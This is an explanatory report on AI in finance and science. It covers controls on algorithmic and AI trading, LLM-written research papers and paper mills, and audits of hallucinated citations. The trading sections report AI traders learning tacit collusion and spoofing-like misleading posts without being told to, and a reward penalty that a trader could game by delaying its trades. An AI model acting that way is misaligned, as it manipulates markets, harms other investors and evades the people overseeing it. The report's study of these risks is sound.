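Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked such a check in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The account that collected the resulting shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that could block an order. The $12 million fine against Knight was the SEC's first penalty under the rule.

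European Union rules impose similar duties on firms that run trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, cap the size and number of its orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. It must also check every year that its systems can handle twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months.

These controls work best when a program sends orders that its owner never wanted. They would probably miss the failures in the experiments with AI traders. The programs that learned to collude tacitly traded less than competing programs would have, and the LLMs that acted on false commentary placed ordinary orders. A limit on order size would have let most of these orders through.

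In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She added that current rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that people cannot realistically approve everything an agent does. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers called her remarks a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

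A kill switch for AI traders would require someone to decide within minutes that a model was faulty, probably during a price fall that might have a real cause. Switching off the traders would also remove their offers to buy. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell. If AI agents came to provide most of those offers, a kill switch could cause the shortage of buyers that regulators wanted to prevent.

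### Manipulation without intent

American law defines spoofing partly by intent. In 2015 prosecutors won the first criminal conviction for spoofing, against the trader Michael Coscia, partly because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". Nobody asked the learning trader in Byrd's experiment to mislead anyone, so in a similar case a prosecutor might find no one who intended to spoof, unless the firm noticed what its program was doing and let it continue.

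One solution is to judge trades by their effects. Under EU market abuse rules, orders that give or are likely to give misleading signals can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended. A trader can defend them by showing a legitimate reason. Regulators still have to tell misleading orders from ordinary ones, which is hard because trading programs cancel many orders innocently, such as when news makes a posted price out of date.

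Lawmakers could also make firms pay for any harm their programs cause, even if nobody was careless or meant to cause it. This would give firms a strong reason to test a program for manipulation before using it. A firm could, for example, run it in a simulated market and check whether the program still makes money when other traders ignore its messages and cancelled orders. But liability deters only firms that expect someone to trace the harm back to them.

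Breeden suggested investigating whether the goals of AI agents could include public policy aims. In Byrd's experiment, this might mean subtracting a penalty from the trader's reward whenever its posts were misleading. Misleading posts would be hard to identify. If the penalty applied only to posts that contradicted the trader's next order, it could learn to wait a minute before trading.

Laws against manipulation protect the information in prices more directly than trading halts do, because they target trades and messages that mislead people. But they do not cover all harmful behaviour. Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, and programs that learn to collude by trial and error have none. Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in October that the pace of technological change had magnified the risk of market abuse, along with volatility and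 concentration, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

### Testing many agents together

A test of one AI trader cannot show what happens when hundreds respond to the same event. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that agents that each pass an audit can still be dangerously fragile as a group if they respond to common influences. Suppose each of 100 agents typically buys or sells 1,000 shares too many. If their errors are independent, most cancel out and the total error is typically 10,000 shares. If all the agents make the same error, the total is 100,000 shares. An auditor who examined any one agent would find the same 1,000-share error in both cases.

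Central banks have started to test how AI traders behave as a group. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which LLMs act as portfolio managers. The BIS, which serves central banks, is working on the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They plan to compare the LLMs with traders that follow fixed rules, find out what makes the LLMs' behaviour correlated, and see how the LLMs react under stress. They also aim to test possible interventions. Before the project launched, the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

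Such tests need to include several kinds of AI. The European Central Bank describes an experiment in which AI agents decide whether to withdraw from an investment fund. An agent may withdraw because the fund's assets look weak or because it expects others to withdraw. Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to runs, in which they withdrew together. LLMs were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. A regulator who tested only one of these designs would learn little about the other.

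A simulation's realism also depends on the information its agents receive. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, the LLM traders did harm only when they read false commentary, so a test that used only accurate news could make a dangerous market look safe.

### Finding out which models firms use

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators across the world's major economies. Its *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) suggests indicators for tracking how firms use AI and includes a case study on dependence on outside providers. The FSB acknowledges that both this dependence and correlations between markets are particularly hard to monitor, because data are scarce and AI systems keep changing.

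In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms (summarised by the law firm Orrick, 2026). They cover board oversight, testing, human supervision and the risks of relying on outside providers, including concentrated supply chains. Most concern how a firm manages its own systems. A firm could follow them carefully without knowing that its rivals' AI would misread a report in the same way as its own.

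European firms already have to identify the algorithm behind each trade when they report it to regulators. But each firm assigns its own codes to its algorithms, so regulators cannot tell from the codes whether two firms' programs use the same LLM. A register of the underlying models would help regulators find everyone affected by a fault in one model.

Supervisors had more urgent concerns than autonomous trading in 2026. Breeden's most urgent concern was cyberattacks, which the FSB (2026) also emphasised in an August letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey. In October 2025 Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 the FPC was more worried. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is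 to control AI agents, individually and in groups, and warned that common technologies and providers were linking financial firms more closely.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC still considered the use of AI agents in critical financial functions limited and wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained more authority. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many firms let agents trade.

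### Changing how AI advisers trade

Kohli used the simulation of AI wealth advisers to compare possible remedies. The advisers managed 5% of the market, and most clients used the same provider's model. Each result below is a remedy's effect on the fall in share prices that the advisers' trading caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
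| Divide clients equally among ten providers | No clear change | No clear effect on clients |
| Tailor opinions much more to each client | 6% larger | Clients gain 0.41 points a year after adjusting for risk |
| Add a lot of random noise to opinions | 12% larger | Clients lose 2.26 points a year |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller | Clients gain 0.40 points a year |
| Vary the advisers' risk rules | 52% smaller | No clear effect on clients |
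| Cap the advisers' total trading on heavy days | 35% smaller | The cap applies on 14.6% of days |
| Combine the last three | 63% smaller | The cap applies on 0.7% of days |

Giving the advisers different opinions does not help because the worst falls come from their risk rules, which can still be the same.

More varied opinions can even make these falls slightly worse, because of how the model sets prices. Kohli assumes that unabsorbed orders move a price in proportion to the square root of their size. Suppose shared opinions have left 4 units of net buying in stock A and 4 units of net selling in stock B, so A is 2 points too high and B is 2 points too low. The advisers' risk rules then make them sell 1 unit of each. A drops to √3, or 1.73 points too high, and B to √5, or 2.24 points too low, so the average price falls by only 0.25 points. If the advisers' opinions had cancelled out beforehand,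 both stocks would have started at their correct prices and fallen by a full point. When Kohli made the effect proportional to the size of the orders, the cushioning from shared opinions mostly disappeared, but varied opinions still did not reduce the falls.

The best remedy depends on the rule advisers use to limit risk. Advisers that sell when prices become volatile all see the same volatility, even when they trade more slowly. Varying their rules cut the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. For advisers that halve a client's investments after a 15% loss, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34% because it broke up very large sales. Varying this rule made no clear difference, since clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times.

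Using a variety of models still helps when only one provider's model fails, and it may also discourage attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that a model becomes a more attractive target as more agents use it, because one successful attack affects them all. Using different models, separating the systems or blocking the dangerous trades would help. Kohli found that when a false report misled every provider's model, combining the three trading remedies reduced the resulting fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

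Kohli's results also suggest that a register of models would give poor warning of market-wide selling. In 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers predicted almost none of the variation in later falls. A measure based on the advisers' total trading, price volatility and the effect of trades on prices predicted 56%. Supervisors could calculate this measure without seeing any client's trades, because cryptography can combine the platforms' figures and reveal only the total.

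### Calmer prices and more accurate prices

The advisers in Kohli's simulation follow equations, trade only 20 large American stocks and face no rivals who try to profit from their mistakes. Real rivals might buy when the advisers sell too much, which would make prices fall less. They might also notice a sale spread over five days and sell ahead of it, as fast traders seem to do with other large orders.

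More importantly, the model assumes that the advisers' opinions contain no information about what stocks are worth. In the model, any price change they cause is therefore an error, so slowing their trades can only help. But if real advisers had read a company's accounts correctly, spreading their purchases over five days would make the price slower to reflect that information. Varying the risk rules is more likely to protect information, because it breaks up sales that have little to do with a company's value without delaying trades based on research.

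A manager or lender usually needs an accurate price for one company, and that price can be wrong even when the whole market is calm. The combined remedies reduced the largest pricing errors between stocks by 24%, and tailoring opinions to each client reduced them by 10%. Dividing clients among ten providers again made no clear difference, probably because Kohli assumed that models from different providers agree about half the time.

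Low volatility on its own is a poor goal. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, a price that never moved would have had no volatility, but it would have been much less accurate than the constantly moving price that well-informed LLMs produced. Supervisors who want informative prices also have to keep research profitable. Few of the 2026 proposals address this, although the Tick Size Pilot suggests that trading rules can affect how much research investors do.

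## Research papers that cost little to write

Journal editors often decide after a quick look whether to send a paper to reviewers. Precise writing used to help them decide, because a team that has spent years refining an idea can usually explain it exactly. It was a weak clue, since some good researchers write badly, but editors could check it with almost no effort. As in Spence's model, the clue worked only while weak researchers found precise writing harder to produce, and an LLM can now polish any paper in minutes.

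### Higher output and a reversed clue

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the websites arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law).

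To infer who had used an LLM, the researchers took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new text, an LLM probably wrote about a quarter of that text's sentences. The researchers combined this kind of evidence from many words, and counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if the estimated LLM-written share of its abstract was above 10%. This method misses authors who heavily edit what the LLM wrote, and it cannot show which co-author used an LLM.

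After an author's first LLM-assisted preprint, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with authors who showed no sign of using LLMs. The smallest gain in any group was 23.7%, among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3%, among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. These authors had posted about two papers a year on average, so the rise amounts to an extra half to one paper a year.

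LLMs may not have caused all of the increase in output. An author who is about to finish several papers has more reason to try an LLM, and more papers in which the method could detect it. With a stricter detection threshold, output seemed to rise even before the first detected use. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this early rise to LLM use that the stricter test missed.

They measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard readability formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

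complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.8

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores −29. If longer words raise the average to 2.0 syllables per word, the score rises to −12.

Among preprints with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to. The pattern was the same for abstracts with more promotional language. Such language was also more common in LLM-assisted abstracts. On arXiv, it made up 1.64% of the words in those abstracts, compared with 0.97% in others.

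The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint had been published by June 2024. Some preprints had been online for only a few weeks by then, but the result held when they allowed for each paper's field and age. It also held for reviewers' scores of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, which slow publication could not affect.

Both measures depend on reviewers' opinions. Reviewers may have admired complex writing when they took it for expertise, then turned against it once it reminded them of ChatGPT. If so, the reversal would partly reflect a change in reviewers' tastes, and the research behind the LLM-assisted papers might be no worse. Checking whether other teams could reproduce the results would help separate the two explanations.

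### Why more submissions can make an acceptance worth less

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. It accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, slightly more than it had received three years earlier. Submissions to CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same period. Interest in AI research was already growing quickly, so the ICML figures don't isolate the effect of LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues left AI papers out of their output estimates for this reason.

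*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a management journal, *Organization Science*. It covers all 6,957 papers submitted since 2021, including the rejected ones. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before, compared with a rise of about 20% during the pandemic. A commercial detector scored each abstract for AI-written text. The number of papers with little or no such text fell, while the number with more of it rose enough to offset that decline and account for the growth.

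Some of those authors would have written their papers anyway and only changed how they wrote them. But AI writing increased most at universities that had changed where they published after an influential list of journals appeared in 2005. That suggests easier writing adds the most papers where careers depend on publishing in particular journals.

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of good papers and 15% of bad ones, and a conference receives 400 good papers and 600 bad ones. About 76% of the accepted papers will be good. If a few years later the conference still receives 400 good papers but 3,600 bad ones, that share falls to about 34%, and an acceptance becomes much weaker evidence that a paper is good.

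| Submissions | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 good, 600 bad | 280 | 90 | 76% |
| 400 good, 3,600 bad | 280 | 540 | 34% |

Reviewers are as careful as before. They still accept 70% of good papers and 15% of bad ones, so an acceptance still multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 70/15, or about 4.7. But only 10% of submissions are now good, down from 40%. For 76% of accepted papers to be good again, reviewers would have to accept only 2.5% of bad papers instead of 15%. They are more likely to become less accurate, since each of them may have more papers to read.

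The example assumes that all the extra papers are bad. If good papers had also increased sixfold, the share of good papers would not have fallen, and nobody has measured that share among ICML's submissions. At *Organization Science*, the editors do seem to have judged the extra papers weaker. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that they desk-rejected most AI-written papers and rarely invited revisions. This protected the journal's readers, but the volunteer editors had to screen every paper.

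### Paper mills

Some authors buy their papers from paper mills, businesses that produce research papers and sell them or authorships on them. Many of these papers contain invented data or reused images, and a mill may sell places on one author list to people in several countries. Brokers then get the papers into journals, sometimes with an editor's help.

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues found signs of this cooperation in the journal *PLOS ONE*. They flagged 45 editors whose records were very unlikely to be due to chance. These 45 were 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but they handled 30.2% of the articles it later retracted. More than half of these editors had also written articles that the journal retracted.

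The study also followed ARDA, a company whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, later dropped a third of the journals it shared with ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and added new ones. One journal on ARDA's list covered HIV/AIDS care but published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

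Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific articles doubled every 15. At those rates, suspected mill articles would increase 16-fold in six years, while the total would grow by about a third. Publishers had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected articles the researchers could trace.

This is the best available estimate, but it counts only the articles that somebody noticed. Most paper-mill articles probably remain undetected, and part of the growth may come from more people looking for them. The trend also began before ChatGPT. The researchers projected it forward from about 2020, and most of the articles they found that shared images with one another were published between 2016 and 2020.

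### Formulaic papers from open health data

Newer mass-produced papers often use real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview and examination data from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round. Anyone can download the results, and free software loads them into statistics programs. A researcher can pick one of hundreds of variables, such as vitamin D, pair it with a disease and report whether the two are related.

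Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 such papers. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Even honest analyses produce false findings when people run enough of them. By the usual standard, a variable unrelated to depression has a 5% chance of appearing linked to it. Someone who tested 700 such variables would expect about 35 false findings and could write a paper about each. Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter test, which allows for the number of comparisons, to 28 published links with depression, and only 13 passed. The other 15 may still be real, but the test may also have been too lenient, because it allowed only for the 28 published comparisons and authors may have tried many more.

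Many papers also repeat one another. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, 2025) searched for NHANES papers that linked the same factor to the same condition in similar populations. They found 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three of the repeated papers linked vitamin D to depression. A more careful study had found that the link disappeared after allowing for diet quality and access to food, but it had only two citations, while the three had 30 between them.

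Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, identified nine health datasets whose use had risen unusually fast. Together they appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,577 more than the trend up to 2022 predicted. The papers' titles also became more alike. Among papers using one American mortality database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

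### What AI added

ChatGPT cannot have caused all of the surge in formulaic papers, because the surge began shortly before its release at the end of November 2022. Suchak and colleagues found 33 such papers for that year, eight times the earlier average. Free software had already made the analysis easy, and universities were rewarding people for publishing more.

These studies of health datasets infer AI use from the timing of the papers and how alike they are. None measured how many authors used AI. Spick and colleagues say they cannot tell paper mills from individuals using an LLM on their own. Some of the growth may also have legitimate causes, such as new data released by UK Biobank, one of the nine datasets.

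There is better evidence that AI has made such papers faster to write and harder to catch. Maupin and colleagues had LLMs rewrite published NHANES papers and then altered the numbers to suit a slightly different group of people. Each of the three papers took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no single source that matched more than 5% of any of them, too little to flag.

To get past plagiarism checks, some paper mills rewrote text with odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Investigators learned to search for these phrases, but Spick and colleagues note that the new formulaic papers rarely contain them.

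*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, have stopped considering studies based only on NHANES. A careful researcher with a good question but no other data now has fewer places to publish.

### Authors writing in a second language

Many honest researchers benefit when papers take less work to write. A biologist in Seoul no longer has to spend weeks on English or pay someone to correct it. This may explain why Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors with Asian names. Good English partly reflected where someone grew up, so losing it as a clue to a paper's quality also makes the process fairer in one respect.

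It is less clear that these authors get more papers accepted. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were among the most likely to write with AI. Gartenberg and colleagues found that using AI did not help these teams in review and may have hurt them. However, the study inferred authors' language from where they worked, which misclassifies an American working in France, and authors with weaker papers may have relied on AI more. The result is also compatible with higher output, because someone can write more papers without improving each paper's chances of acceptance.

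The share of a paper that AI writes may matter. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to lightly copyedit their own article, which scored 8.8% on their detector, below their 15% cutoff for little or no AI writing. An author who uses an LLM only to correct grammar gets most of the help with English that it can offer, while a paper written entirely by an LLM looks to a busy editor much like the work of someone with nothing to report.

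### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Papers that take little effort to write can also contain valuable results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians could not have judged from the polish of the writing which proofs were right.

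OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). That is 0.4% of the total, though one day is not long enough to find every mistake in hundreds of papers.

About 45% of the manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as a series of small logical steps, and its software rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. Readers only need to confirm that the statement in the code matches the theorem in the paper, which is usually much quicker than following the whole argument.

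With a check like this, the number of bad submissions matters far less. If reviewers in the earlier example could reject every bad paper automatically, all the accepted papers would be good, whether the conference had received 600 bad ones or 3,600. Mathematicians would still have to decide which correct results were worth reading about, which is harder when hundreds of new papers appear in a day.

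Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Anyone can download the NHANES data, rerun a study of vitamin D and depression, and get the same correlation. The calculation may be correct even though the study wrongly ignored diet, and a reviewer has to know enough about the subject to notice the omission.

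## References to works that do not exist

Readers who cannot judge a paper's argument can at least look up the works it cites. Early in 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, a permanent identifier for articles, did not lead to his preprint. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), one of the dental paper's co-authors said that ChatGPT had been used to help find sources and that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from an LLM.

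When an LLM cites a work that does not exist, researchers call the reference hallucinated. An LLM writes references as it writes other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it often combines pieces of real publications. Naddaf and Quill print one example that names three researchers who had published together. Its title uses words from their papers, the journal is real, and the volume and page numbers fit the year. The DOI starts like others from that journal but does not link to anything. When GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health for an experiment, nearly 20% of its 176 references were to works that did not exist.

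### Two audits with very different results

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases, used an LLM to discard entries that were not academic works, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

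Some titles went unmatched even before LLMs, because databases miss obscure works and software misreads reference lists. The researchers therefore counted only the increase over the pre-LLM share of unmatched titles. By August 2025, that increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued until December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references that year.

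These references were spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published a similar audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that they checked only references with a PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main biomedical index. These made up 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references. Their software compared each reference with the record for its number. If the two did not match, it searched four databases for the work and classed the reference as fabricated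 if none contained it.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had reached one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277.

Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their rates for PubMed Central in late 2025 differ about 20-fold:

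| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | All academic references in a 10% sample of papers | The 77% of references with a PubMed number |
| What counted as fake | The rise in unmatched titles since LLMs spread | Each reference missing from all four databases |
| Share of references | 0.27% (August 2025) | About 0.013% (last quarter of 2025) |
| Fakes per 100 papers | About 14 | About 0.5 |

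The audit by Topaz and colleagues covered only references with a PubMed number, which probably explains most of the gap. A work that does not exist has no such number, so a fake could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong one. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software had attached the number of a similar real article. Most fakes should therefore be among the 23% of references that the audit left out. If all the fakes that Zhao and colleagues estimated were in that group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, less than the rate on SSRN.

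The two teams also counted fakes differently. Topaz and colleagues identified each one individually. About 91% of the references their system classed as fabricated were fabricated, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not measure how many it missed. Zhao and colleagues counted any unusual rise in unmatched titles, which could include real works if authors had begun to cite more sources that databases do not cover. Neither audit was designed to count real titles with invented authors as fakes, but *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller audit of computing education papers, did count them.

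*Nature*'s analysis suggests that Topaz and colleagues found only a small part of the problem. Naddaf and Quill describe how the company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on more than 4,000 publications released in 2025 by five large publishers. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. In another 22, all the flagged references were to real works, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

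That is about 1.6% of the sample, or seven times the share of papers that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. If the same share held for all of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Each affected paper would need about nine fakes to reach an average of 14 per 100 papers. But the tool also flagged a few hundred other publications as risky, and nobody checked those by hand.

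Automated audits can also mistake real references for fabricated ones. The first version of İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (January 2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of LLM research could not be traced. The software had misread PDF files. In November, after rereading the reference lists from the surveys' source files, İlter corrected the result to 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they took most of their references from structured files and subtracted the errors that predated LLMs.

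Neither large audit can prove that an LLM invented a particular reference, but the timing is consistent with LLM use, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing also had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). Paper mills may have contributed too. CIDRAP mentions two authors central to 11 papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated references.

Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite works that did not exist, perhaps because they knew too little of the literature to notice. On arXiv, last authors on papers with such citations had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on similar papers. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about the same number.

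### How many survive checking

Moderators at arXiv screen papers before posting them but do not routinely check the references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, which suggests that such references often accompany other faults. Even so, 78.8% of the hallucinated references were in papers that passed moderation.

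The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after peer review. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had fewer hallucinated references and those in the bottom tenth had more, with no clear trend in between.

The 85.3% covers only preprints that journals accepted, so it does not show how many fakes journals keep out by rejecting papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Grounded AI says its tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. The company sells the tool, but its account fits Johnston's. Journals seem to catch many fakes when they look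 for them, while ordinary peer review rarely removes one from a paper that is otherwise good enough to publish.

Publishers rarely correct papers that cite nonexistent works. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

### Why a fake reference matters

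Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the fake references were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two. He thinks a correction is enough when the fake references have little to do with a paper's findings. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers.

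The dental paper supports the milder view. Its reference was a garbled version of a real preprint, the journal corrected it, and the co-author said the error had not affected the conclusions. Nine of the 13 fakes İlter found also distorted a real work. Two of those nine carried the work's correct arXiv number, so a reader who followed the number would have found the real paper. A fake reference therefore shows that the author did not check the entry, but the author may still have read the source unless the reference is wholly invented.

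A fake reference is also evidence that the paper's other references may not have been checked. Suppose an author pastes in an LLM's suggestions without checking them, and one in five is invented, as in the GPT-4o experiment. Each fake then comes with, on average, four real references that the author did not check either. If a better model invents only one in 50, each fake comes with an average of 49. Fakes would become rarer as models improved, but each one would indicate more unchecked references.

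Long before LLMs, authors cited works they had not read. Nair, writing for the publishing services company Enago, describes research by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who studied how misprints spread from one reference list to another. They estimated that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers without reading the original. But a reader can follow a copied reference to a real work and check whether it supports the claim.

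The harm a fabricated reference does depends on how the paper uses it. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) imagine a review that finds that five of 100 articles mention a side effect of a drug. If an LLM invented all five, the finding rests on made-up data. They argue that this can count as misconduct when the author used AI and did not check its output. Such cases may not be rare, since Topaz and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz says some of the fakes already appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

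Later authors can repeat a fake reference even if they try to check it. Information Matters explains that Google Scholar lists works it has found only in other papers' references, so a search for a non-existent article may seem to confirm that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had become much more common since 2024. They may have missed the most widely repeated fakes, because they counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

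*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and points out that such references existed before LLMs. An author who cites one may have copied it without using AI.

A chatbot that searches the open web can pick up these entries too. Specialised tools such as Elicit and Consensus avoid most of the problem by retrieving papers from a fixed database and checking the references with ordinary code. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and concluded that the tools almost never invent one. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and searching for the title will not reveal that error.

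### Real works that LLMs choose

Hallucinated references have little direct effect on citation counts, because they are a small share of all references and most add nothing to the count of any real paper. LLMs could change the counts much more by recommending real works.

Zhao and colleagues found signs that LLMs favour prominent researchers. The identifiable people named in hallucinated references had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. In their real references, papers with hallucinated references also tended to cite more productive and more cited researchers than similar papers without hallucinated references did.

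Kusumegi and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that audit, found that LLMs seemed to broaden what researchers read. They compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who used Google. After Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, its users opened books 26% more often, relative to Google's users, and chose newer and less-cited papers. Authors who began writing with LLMs also became 12% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average, and no more highly cited than before.

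The two results can both be true. Authors can cite both more prominent people and less-cited papers, because a famous professor's new paper has few citations. The studies also cover different authors and periods. Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors before and after they started using LLMs, including those who used them only to polish text, and their data end in June 2024. Zhao and colleagues looked at authors whose papers contained a fake reference, up to August 2025, when AI tools that search for sources were more common. Those authors were also less experienced, so they might have relied on famous names even without an LLM.

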